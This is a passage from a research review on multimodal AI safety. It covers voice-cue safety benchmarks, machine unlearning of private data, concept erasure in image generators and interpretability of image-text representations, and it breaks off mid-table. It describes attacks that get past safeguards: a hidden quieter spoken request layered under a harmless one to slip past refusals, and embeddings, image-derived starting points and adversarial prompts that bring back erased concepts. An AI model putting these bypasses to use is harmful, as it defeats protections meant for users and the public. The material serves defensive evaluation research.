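| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 | 49.3 | 90.0 | 40.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 92.5 | 76.1 | 84.5 | 42.5 |

Qwen3-Omni identified the child's voice in 90 percent of the recordings but almost never took it into account. The recognition scores may slightly overstate how well models recognize a child's voice. Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio scored about 1 percent on the child's voice, which suggests that nearly all the recordings in that test were of children. A model that tended to answer "child" would then score well even if it made little use of the audio.

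Writing the cue into the request gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Let $A$ be the share of safe responses when the cue is only audible, $T$ the share when the same model reads a transcript that states the cue, and $R$ the best result of three text models given that transcript. The shortfall splits into two parts:

$$R-A=(T-A)+(R-T)$$

The first part is the model's gain when the cue is given in words, and the second is its remaining error. For Gemini 3 Pro and a child's voice, the shortfall of 53.0 points splits into 45.5 and 7.5. The model mostly gives the expected response once the text says that the speaker is a child. For an angry voice, the shortfall is 72.5 points, and only 15.7 of them disappear when the text mentions the anger. The model doesn't seem to have learned the response the benchmark requires here, which is to calm the speaker down before explaining how to use a sharpened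 knife.

Models can learn to act on sound. When a user asked about something sensitive while other people were talking nearby, Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3 percent of cases. GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8.3 percent of them, although it detected the other voices in 57.5 percent.

Voices also affected judgments in which they should not have mattered. In one set of tasks, two people with the same qualifications compete for a job, and the fair answer is to prefer neither. When the spoken words stated a difference such as gender, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 53.2 percent of the English questions about competence, compared with 69.3 percent for typed questions. When only the voices or background sounds differed, it stayed neutral in 4.0 percent. The question pushed models to choose, which made them look less fair than they might otherwise. Offering a neutral option raised the average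 neutral rate for the voice-only questions from 2.8 to 14.3 percent, but it raised the rate for stated differences by about as much, so the gap remained.

Wang and colleagues infer that safety training treats speech mainly as a source of words. The image results are consistent with this, since models refused pictures of harmful text more often than pictures of harmful scenes. If that is right, adding spoken versions of written requests to safety training would not help models much in responding to a child's voice. The training would need examples in which the right answer to the same words depends on who says them.

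### When the risk lies in the combination

Several benchmarks cover three or more modalities. Omni-SafetyBench and OutSafe-Bench, both from 2025, use text, images, video and audio, and VA-SafetyBench uses text, video and audio. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison, Omni-SafetyBench fully covers requests that cross modalities and OutSafe-Bench partly covers them. None of the three has items whose words and sound call for different responses. *VoxSafeBench* does, but it combines speech only with other sounds, not with images.

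In one of its composed requests, a user asks for help looping some audio at a school exhibition. The audio, which can be heard behind the user's voice, is a fascist-era anthem. On this and similar requests, Gemini 3 Pro responded safely in 50.9 percent of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 33.4 percent, and every other model in less than 14 percent. The best text model responded safely every time when given a transcript that described the background sound.

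In another task, the models judged whether a recording was suitable. One example was a physics explanation with sexual sounds in the background. Seven of the eight model versions were also tested on the same speech over harmless sounds. They judged 90.8 percent of the harmless recordings correctly and 46.9 percent of the unsafe ones, so they leaned heavily toward approval. Here the models often missed the background sound. Even when asked about it directly, none of them detected the unsafe background more than 55.5 percent of the time.

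An attacker can also hide one spoken request under another. In one example, a voice asks about the weekend's weather while a quieter one asks how to pick a lock. Depending on the model and language, 5 to 15 percent of responses to such recordings were unsafe. Depending on the model, 47 to 82 percent of those unsafe responses involved a hidden request that the same model handled safely when it was played alone. These percentages are based on only 27 to 77 unsafe responses per model, but overlapping the requests does seem to get some of them past refusals that otherwise work.

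### Private facts unlearned from spoken questions

The main evidence on removed knowledge and speech is Liu's study from September 2026. Liu invented about 800 people, gave them private details such as phone numbers, salaries and passwords, and taught these to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B using spoken questions with written answers. The model also learned harmless facts about the same people, such as their hobbies. After 40 passes through the data, it gave the private detail for 49.4 percent of the test questions. These had the same wording as the training questions but used different synthetic voices.

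Liu then tried to remove the private details with gradient ascent, refusal training, DPO and a method called task arithmetic. For task arithmetic, Liu trained a copy of the original model on the private details alone and subtracted a fraction $\lambda$ of the resulting change from the weights $\theta$ of the model that had learned everything:

$$\theta_u=\theta-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{private}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

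Every method involved a trade-off between forgetting the private details and keeping the harmless facts. The table compares settings that brought leakage just below 10 percent and a model that never learned the private details. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Private details given | Harmless facts correct | General audio questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
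| Gradient ascent | 9.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| DPO | 8.6 | 53.7 | 63.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 8.5 | 50.4 | 61.5 |
| Refusal training | 7.9 | 43.7 | 63.7 |
| Never taught the private details | 0.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 |

Gradient ascent did best at this level, but when Liu pushed it until leakage reached 1.0 percent, accuracy on the harmless facts fell to 37.0 percent. The refusal-trained model had also started to refuse harmless questions about the same people.

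Liu tested the unlearned models only with spoken questions, so nobody knows whether typed questions would bring back the private details. The training changed both the backbone and the speech projector. A typed question bypasses the projector, so any forgetting that depends on it would disappear, but the changes to the backbone could still affect the answer. In UNLINK-VL, much of the effect of image-based unlearning carried over to text. The effect of speech-based unlearning might carry over more fully because a spoken question still contains the person's name. Typing Liu's 1,000 test questions into the unlearned models would be an easy way to find out. Reworded versions should be tested too, since the study used the same wording for each private question in training and testing.

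### Overwriting answers about music

A June 2026 study by Liu, Yuan and colleagues seems to show that knowledge reached through text is more fragile than the same knowledge reached through sound. They studied overwriting, in which new training damages earlier abilities, rather than deliberate removal. They asked four audio models about the mood, genre or instruments of pieces of music, giving the models either the recording or a written description of it.

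The models first trained on correct answers with both kinds of input. They then trained on wrong answers of the same type, so that a calm piece might become an energetic one, again with both kinds of input. The researchers tested them on 500 questions that were not in the training data. The score $S$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the model's answer and the correct one, so a higher score means a closer match in meaning. For question $i$ and input type $p$, the loss is the score after the first stage minus the score after the second:

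$$F_{i,p}=S^{(1)}_{i,p}-S^{(2)}_{i,p}$$

The gap is the average difference between the losses for text ($T$) and audio ($A$) over all $n$ questions:

$$\Delta D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_{i,T}-F_{i,A}\right)$$

On Qwen2-Audio, the average loss was 0.289 with descriptions and 0.235 with recordings, a gap of 0.054. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 0.029 to 0.106. Dividing these gaps by the standard deviation of the differences gives effect sizes of about 0.2 to 0.5, which are small to moderate. The researchers broke down one Qwen2-Audio run by question category, and only two of the five larger categories showed a significant gap on their own.

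Liu and colleagues tested several explanations on Qwen2-Audio. The gap was 0.032 when they used only recordings for the overwriting and 0.071 when they used only descriptions. It stayed between 0.050 and 0.064 when they added noise to the audio projector, froze parts of the model, mixed in some of the earlier training data, or replaced the wrong answers with an unrelated task that had correct labels. They conclude that the route through which a model learns something affects how easily the model forgets it.

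There is a simpler explanation that these controls don't rule out. The models scored higher with descriptions than with recordings before the overwriting, so they had more to lose. Subtracting the average losses from the starting scores gives the scores afterward:

| Model | Text before | Audio before | Text after | Audio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.773 | 0.719 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
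| SALMONN | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.795 | 0.692 | 0.514 | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.506 | 0.507 |

On every model, both kinds of input ended at almost the same score, so the difference in how far they fell almost exactly equals text's initial lead. Both may simply have fallen to the level of a plausible wrong answer. The researchers adjusted for how much each kind of input had gained in the first stage, which is different from its score at the end of that stage.

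Another of their controls fits this explanation. They had a speech synthesizer read the descriptions aloud and compared the results with those for typed descriptions. Both started at 0.777, and their losses of 0.292 and 0.302 did not differ significantly. The difference between text and sound may still be partly real, because a second measure, based on the probability of the correct answer, also fell more for text than for sound in the main experiment.

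The experiment is also weaker evidence about stored knowledge than its conclusion suggests. Every model learned from both recordings and descriptions, so the test compares how the models were asked, not how they learned. The prompt also contained the recording or description, and the test questions were not among those the researchers had overwritten. The models mainly lost the ability to answer questions about music included in the prompt.

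The loss of that ability carried over between modalities much more than the loss of individual facts did in UNLINK-VL. The published gaps imply that overwriting with descriptions alone lowered the text score by about 0.30 and the audio score by about 0.22, so roughly three quarters of the effect carried over to the recordings. Overwriting with recordings alone lowered the text score even more than the audio score.

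## Concepts erased from image generators

Developers use concept erasure to try to remove an image generator's ability to depict something, such as an artist's style, an object or a celebrity's face. These concepts have both a name and an appearance, and most erasure methods use the name to specify what to remove.

### From a prompt to a picture

Nearly all of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of vectors written $c$. The generator then starts from random noise and takes a series of small steps, often 50. At each step $t$, a denoising network predicts the noise in the current state $z_t$, and the program removes part of it. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder converts into pixels at the end.

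The prompt influences the denoising network through cross-attention layers. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

A typical value of $\alpha$ is 7.5. If the user types nothing, the term in brackets is zero, but the network still produces a picture from the noise and what it has learned about pictures in general.

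### Erasing by name

The method that many later studies use as a baseline comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the concept's name and no example pictures. They kept a frozen copy of the model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trained the new weights $\theta$ to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

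If $c$ stands for "Van Gogh," the bracket is the direction in which the name shifts the picture. After training, the name shifts the picture the opposite way, with a strength set by $\eta$. Training takes 1,000 small updates, whereas retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data to make version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

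The loss covers only the network's prediction when the prompt contains the name. It doesn't constrain what the network does with a partly generated Van Gogh when the prompt is empty. Training may therefore stop the name from producing the picture but leave the network's ability to generate it mostly intact.

Gandikota and colleagues chose which weights to change based on what they wanted to erase. One version of their method, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which they describe as a "gateway to the prompt." They recommended it for artists' styles because it leaves similar styles alone. ESD-u changes the other layers and is meant for content such as nudity, which should not appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They claimed that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights.

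### Drawing the concept without its name

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) contradicted that claim within the year in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested seven erasure methods and recovered erased concepts from all of them by using inputs other than the concept's name, without changing any weights. For ten kinds of object, averaged over the methods, an image classifier recognized the erased object in 9.9 percent of the pictures when the prompt named it and in 57.9 percent with the other inputs, compared with 77.9 percent for the original model.

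Two of the seven methods steer the generation process without changing the model's weights. They did worst, with return rates of 76 and 80 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent for the five that change the weights. Results also varied greatly by object. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, churches never reappeared, but parachutes did in 93 percent of pictures.

Pham and colleagues suggest that these methods amount to "input filtering." Their tests required access to the erased model's weights and some example pictures of the concept. Optimized inputs could in principle produce a concept the model had never learned, so they also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out for one of the models. Recovery worked much less well for the missing digit, so most of the objects probably came back because the erased models could still draw them.

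### Return rates for different inputs

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of input on the same erased models. The first is an ordinary text prompt. The second is a learned embedding, a vector made from example pictures that takes the place of a word, as in tools that let users add their own pet or product to a generator. The third is a starting point derived from an existing image and used instead of random noise, as is common in image editing.

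They erased ten everyday things, such as cats and trucks, with three methods: ESD; UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights in a single calculation; and Receler, which also trains the model to resist prompts designed to defeat the erasure. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased object. The original model drew the named object 96.1 percent of the time. They used the image-derived starting points with an empty prompt.

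| Input | Access needed | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name | Text box | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Prompt designed to defeat erasure | Text box | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | Interface that accepts embeddings | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | Erased model's weights | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Image-derived start, from the original model | Interface that accepts starting points | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
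| Image-derived start, from the erased model | Erased model's weights | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler resisted both kinds of prompt and embeddings learned without access to its weights, but it failed when generation started from an image. The other two methods were weaker against text and also failed against images.

Weng and colleagues call access to the erased model's weights "rarely realistic," which is true of a commercial service, but Stable Diffusion's weights are public, and Gandikota and colleagues proposed erasure partly to make it safe to distribute a model. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. A service that accepts only text is exposed to just the first two rows of the table. An editing service that uses its own erased model to derive the starting point from a user's photograph matches the conditions in the last row, even though the user never sees the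 weights. The harm may be small if the result is only a copy of a photograph the user already had.

The prompt used with an image-derived starting point strongly affected how often the erased object returned. With starting points from the original model, Receler's return rate fell from 79.0 percent with an empty prompt to 28.0 percent when the prompt named the object. Receler's erasure depends partly on the name, since the neutral prompts "image" and "object" lowered the rate only to 44.8 and 54.4 percent. For the other two methods, a neutral word lowered the rate almost as much as the name did. UCE's rate was 36.9 percent with "object" and 34.7 percent with the name. An empty prompt leaves the exaggerated difference out of the calculation, while any other prompt brings it back and probably pulls the picture away from its source.

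The main problem with treating these rates as a measure of knowledge is that a model can reproduce an image without having kept the concept. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that even a randomly initialized model, which has learned nothing, can reproduce a target image under some conditions. After controlling for this, they still concluded that visual knowledge persisted after the twelve erasure methods they tested. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had already reached the same conclusion for nine methods in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. With full access to the weights, they found that pictures of erased concepts still corresponded to fairly ordinary starting noise, and they inferred that the methods had erased concepts only "via a text proxy."

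### Which methods hold up

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that some models keep the concept. They ran the first 10 of 50 steps with the original model, then let an erased model finish the picture. They also tried embeddings learned with access to the erased model. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The last column shows how often the model could still draw unrelated concepts.

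| Method | Named in the prompt | Learned embedding | Half-finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods pass the test that uses the concept's name, so a developer who ran only that test would see little difference between them. Models erased by gradient ascent or a task vector almost never completed the half-finished pictures, which shows that the pictures alone were not enough to bring the concept back. The UCE model completed them 62 percent of the time, so it was probably using remaining knowledge of the concept.

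ESD-x and ESD-u test the gateway explanation fairly directly because they use the same loss on different weights. Changing only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) left twice as much recoverable through learned embeddings as changing the other layers (ESD-u). But ESD-u still left 32 percent recoverable, so the choice of weights explains only part of the problem.

Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. The second group resists more inputs but does more damage to unrelated concepts. The methods do not divide neatly between the groups, however. STEREO, which trains against a series of adversarial inputs, resisted learned embeddings but completed a fifth of the half-finished pictures. The task-vector model did well on both tests but could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when part of the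 painting was hidden.

In *VisualErase* (October 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the visual side directly. They made pairs of pictures of the same scene with and without the concept, for example a Van Gogh landscape and a realistic version of it. They added noise to the first picture and trained the model to turn it into the second, both with the original prompt and with an empty one. Another term in the training loss kept the model's behavior on the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

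They compared the new method with earlier ones, using starting points derived from images and with the weights available. After the earlier method STEREO, Van Gogh's name never produced a picture in his style, but 46 percent of the image-derived starting points did, compared with 76 percent in the original model. Taylor Swift's name never produced her face after STEREO, but 94 percent of the image-derived starting points did. The new method reduced the return rate from images to 0 percent for Van Gogh and 6 percent for Swift, and six text-based attacks never recovered Van Gogh's style.

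The version of the method trained only with the prompt left 66 percent of the Van Gogh pictures recoverable from an image, while the version trained only with the empty prompt left 2 percent. The name-based prediction, which Gandikota and colleagues trained, evidently has little effect on this route even when the training material consists of pictures. Training without the prompt also harmed general image quality, but the extra term restored most of it.

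These results cover one artist, one celebrity and nudity on one old model, and the same research group developed both the method and the image-based attack. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, though Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a few examples revived erased concepts. VisualErase may have taught the model to turn Van Gogh pictures into realistic ones without removing what it knows about the style. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), erasure methods that add reference images may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

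A provider can also intervene while the model is generating the image. Weng and colleagues locate the part of the image linked to the erased concept and replace it with noise at one step. In the hardest condition, this lowered the return rate from 93–95 percent to 35–54 percent, depending on the method. The intervention requires no retraining, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

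### What this means for models that answer in text

Erasing a concept by name can work well for that name and still fail for other descriptions of the same thing, even when the input is only text. *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods and found that erased concepts often came back when the prompt described them indirectly. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a common set of tests for twelve erasure techniques, but its tests of whether a concept is gone still all use text prompts.

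The comparison with vision-language models is imperfect, mainly because a starting point derived from a picture already contains much of the desired output, which is a similar picture, whereas a singer's photograph given to a vision-language model doesn't show her birthplace. Learned embeddings are also an imperfect comparison because they enter the generator through the same cross-attention layers as words, although Weng and colleagues count them as a separate modality.

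Stable Diffusion also differs in architecture from a LLaVA-style model. Text influences its pictures through distinct layers, so an edit can change those layers and miss the rest. In a LLaVA-style model, an edit made with text changes backbone weights that images also use. Even among image generators, the results may not generalize. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that the newer Flux models use a different design and that nobody had systematically tested robust erasure on them. *EAR* (2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images piece by piece as a language model generates text, and found few erasure methods for such models. In a model that answers in text, whether an edit to a concept's name can leave the concept reachable through a picture depends on where the text and image routes meet inside the model.

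## Whether a name and a picture reach the same internal representation

If the written name "Taylor Swift" and a photograph of her lead to the same state inside the model, and the model looks up her birthplace from that state, then changing the lookup should affect both kinds of question. Write $h_T^\ell(e)$ for the state that the name of an entity $e$ produces at layer $\ell$, and $h_I^\ell(e)$ for the state that a picture of it produces. Full sharing means that at some layer

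$$h_T^\ell(e)\approx h_I^\ell(e)\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid x)=g\left(h^\ell(e),r\right)$$

Here $r$ is the relation the question asks about, such as place of birth, and $g$ is the remaining layers. The second condition means that all the information those layers use about the entity comes from this one state.

People often mistake three weaker claims for the claim that a name and a picture reach the same internal representation. The representations of names and pictures may be arranged similarly, so that a picture of a cat lies closer to "cat" than to "dog", but this could also be true of two separate stores of facts. A single unit may respond to both the name and the picture without affecting the answer. Changing one internal state may change the answers to both typed and pictured questions, even though that state carries only part of the information the model needs, such as that the subject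 is a singer.

### Neurons and features that respond to both

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to images of the word "spider." These neurons help to explain why a model understands a request written in an image, but they are in CLIP's image encoder, so a typed question never passes through them.

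In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen transformer that had learned only from text. They found neurons in the transformer that respond to particular visual content, and changing the activity of these neurons could remove a concept from the model's caption of an image. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), the neurons that turn visual information into words are in the deeper layers. Captions test whether a model can describe a picture, which is easier than recalling a fact that the picture doesn't show.

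Later studies mostly look for features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, autoencoders with up to 34 million features found directions for many concepts, including famous people and cities. Many of these features also responded to images of the same concept, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Turning features up or down changed the model's behavior in ways that fit their meaning. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found some overlap in LLaVA-1.5 between the most active 1 percent of features for an image and those for text about the same class of object. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary and qualitative.

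Newer studies also provide causal evidence. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model an empty image, switched on one feature in the image encoder and asked the model what it saw. The model described the concept that the feature stood for. A visual feature can therefore lead to the right words, but typed questions bypass the encoder, so text and images don't share the feature itself. In the other direction, *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses models that also generate images to test whether the state at a text position can be turned into a picture of the object described. One of its tests has only 16 questions, about 15 objects.

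### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model brings all its inputs into one space in its middle layers, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. Their basic test asks whether the state for an image, $h_I$, is more similar to the state for its own caption, $h_T$, than to the state for an unrelated caption, $h_{T'}$:

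$$\text{sim}(h_I,h_T)>\text{sim}(h_I,h_{T'})$$

LLaVA and the native model Chameleon passed this test on average on 1,000 captioned photographs, as did SALMONN, an audio model, on recordings with labels such as "duck quacking." This is evidence of similar geometry, but a picture can be closer to its own caption than to other captions and still be far from it.

Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to find the nearest word. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue and black images, the nearest word in its whole vocabulary was the correct color only slightly more than 20 percent of the time at best, though that is far above chance.

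Their interventions are stronger evidence. They showed Chameleon an image with two colors and, from a chosen layer onward, replaced the states for one color with a vector built from the word for a third. They then asked the model which two colors the image contained. At the best layers, it named the new color and the unchanged one in over 80 percent of 48 cases. If the inserted word had only made the model more likely to say that word, it should have disturbed the answer about the other color too.

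In the audio version, Wu and colleagues played the model an animal sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They then added the word vector for a different animal and subtracted the vector for the real one. The stronger they made this change, the more the answer shifted toward the one that fit the inserted animal. Because they had not inserted the words "yes" or "no", the model had to use knowledge about that animal to answer.

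These experiments show that the later layers can use a word vector placed where an image or sound would normally be, but not that a picture produces an equivalent vector by itself. Color words and animal names are also much more common than the names of individuals, and neither experiment involved recalling a specific fact about a person.

The match between images and words also seems to develop gradually across the model's layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured, layer by layer, how well features from the language model could reconstruct the states at image positions. The same researchers later summarized the finding as gradual alignment deeper in the backbone.

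### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP learns by pulling matching images and captions together and pushing other pairs apart, so one might expect a photograph and its caption to end up in nearly the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they don't. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings (the vectors its two encoders output) occupy separate regions, and models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences show the same pattern. The usual measure of this modality gap is the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

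$$\Delta=\mu_I-\mu_T$$

Liang and colleagues found a gap between image and text embeddings even in models with random weights, because each untrained encoder maps its inputs into a different narrow cone. They argued that training then preserves the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the proposed causes in an idealized simulation and still found a gap after training, which suggests that the training objective can create one by itself.

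*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the gap between image and text embeddings and finds that nearly all of them made the embeddings worse at matching images with text, so the gap isn't simply an error that developers should correct. The difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding accounts for most of the gap but not all of it. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), matched pairs also lie far apart, but the angles between images and texts stay much the same from one version of CLIP to another. The two modalities can evidently have a consistent relationship even when their embeddings lie in different places.

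The image and text representations of a single concept can also differ. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of four CLIP-type models, then looked for pairs of features that tended to be active for the same captioned photographs. The image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. Even the best-matched pairs rarely had a distance close to 0. Some of this distance may come from the method, since separately trained autoencoders don't usually find exactly the same directions.

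This evidence shows that image vectors don't start out as substitutes for words, though it doesn't settle what happens inside a LLaVA-style model, which uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. The model's backbone has to turn the vectors into such substitutes, and the depth at which it finishes may determine which facts it can recall.

### Why a pictured entity may arrive too late

Models often recognize a subject in a picture but fail to answer a question about it that they can answer when given its name. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured this using only entities that each model had correctly named from a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3 percent of the questions correctly when given the name and 27.6 percent when given the picture. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL,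 which scored 47.6 percent with the name and 43.3 percent with the picture.

The leading explanation concerns timing. When a question contains a name, the name's positions identify the subject from the start. In the early layers, the MLPs, which transform each vector separately, add facts associated with the name. Attention in the middle and late layers then carries the relevant fact to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

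A picture starts as visual detail that doesn't resemble any word, and the backbone may need half its layers to identify its subject. By then the computation has passed the early MLPs that would have supplied the facts, and it can't use them until the model generates another token.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Too Late to Recall*. They added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which layers mattered for recovering the correct answer. In the text-only backbones, the early layers mattered at the positions of the name, and the middle and late layers mattered at the last position. When the subject was pictured, three LLaVA models used only the middle and late layers at the last position, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the early layers as well.

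They also trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the states at each layer. These classifiers did poorly on the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. They did well throughout on Gemma and Qwen.

Cohen and colleagues found the layer at which the subject's identity passes from the image's positions to the question's by swapping image states between two pictures partway through the computation. When the pictures showed different kinds of subject and the swap was made at any layer up to 14 of LLaVA's 32, the model always named the substitute. When the swap was made at about layer 20, the answer abruptly switched back to the original subject, because its identity had already passed to the question. In two versions of a related model, LLaVA-MORE, the switch came at about layers 17 and 24.

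One of Cohen and colleagues' results doesn't fit the simplest version of the timing account. The LLaVA-MORE models could identify some subjects even when the image states were frozen in the first few layers, so the identity must have been available early. Yet the accuracy gap between named and pictured questions for these subjects was 18 percentage points in both models, compared with 15 and 17 points for subjects identified later. As a share of the accuracy on named questions, the gap was only slightly smaller for the early subjects (41 versus 45 percent in one model and 44 versus 50 percent in the other). Cohen and colleagues suggest that the early identity may stay at the image positions and not reach the question in time.

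### Attempts to make identification earlier

If the identity arrives too late, copying it into an earlier layer should help. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) ran each picture through the model once, recorded the later image states, and inserted them into earlier layers on a second run. Across five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32 percent of the gap between pictures and text. On factual recall, however, it rose by only 0.3 points on Qwen2-VL, 1.8 on Gemma-3 and 2.4 on Pixtral, even though they had chosen the best layers for each.

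Venhoff and colleagues tried the same technique on questions that LLaVA models got wrong and their text-only backbones got right, and recovered 13 percent of the answers. They then ran the version of each question that gives the name through the backbone and copied the output of the backbone's early MLPs into the vision-language model, which recovered 35 percent. Inserting the same output at random positions recovered 16 percent.

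The 35 percent shows that something from the early layers was missing, but not that earlier identification would supply it. The copied output comes from the layers that look up facts, so it may already contain the answer. Venhoff and colleagues also chose where to insert it by estimating which position would push the model toward the backbone's answer. Inserting the model's own later states is a fairer test of timing, and the 13 percent from that test was no better than random insertion.

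Asking the model to reason before answering worked better, probably because it can write down the name and then use that text to recall facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark, again counting only subjects the model had recognized. For models with a separate backbone, the columns for named subjects show results from the original text-only model.

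| Model | Named | Pictured | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The weights of the text-only backbones and the vision-language models aren't identical, so some of the original gap could come from facts lost during image training. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same model both questions.

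Newer models still have some trouble with this step. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 3.2 Vision. In 13 to 21 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognized the subject and answered the question wrongly, but answered correctly once the question included the name. More often, it still failed with the name, so it probably hadn't learned the fact. Recognition here meant answering yes to the correct name and no to three others, which is easier than producing the name.

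In models that reason at length before answering, the main difficulty seems to have shifted to recognition. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and attributed 76.3 percent of their errors to mistaking the subject for something else. Replacing the picture with the name fixed 84.9 percent of those cases, so these models can usually recall the fact once they have the right name in writing. Adding a distinctive detail to the model's reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description.

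### What this predicts for an edited fact

Nikankin and colleagues suggest another reason why a change might not carry over. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reproduced most of the model's performance, once for text and once for pictures. The two sets overlapped by only 18 percent on average. At the token positions holding the question, the overlap was 12 percent, even though the question had the same wording in both versions.

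But exchanging the parts that processed the question or produced the answer hardly changed performance, so different components were doing the same job. Only the parts that processed the name or the picture itself could not replace each other. This redundancy could let a fact survive an edit, since training might change one set of components and leave the other intact.

Suppose developers use typed questions to change the weights of a single layer until the model stops giving the singer's birthplace. The accounts then predict different results:

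| Account | Edit where early layers look up facts from a name | Edit where late layers produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and picture reach one state before the lookup | Both questions fail | Both questions fail |
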